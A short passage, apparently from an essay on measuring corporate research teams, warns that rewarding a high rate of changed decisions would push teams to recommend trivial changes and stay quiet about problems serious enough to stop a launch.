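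Checking whether findings changed decisions would work only if researchers recorded their findings, including awkward ones that a manager would prefer to discuss in person. It would also be a mistake to reward research teams for a high rate of changed decisions, because they could raise the rate by recommending small changes that the company was already likely to make and by keeping quiet about a problem serious enough to stop a launch.
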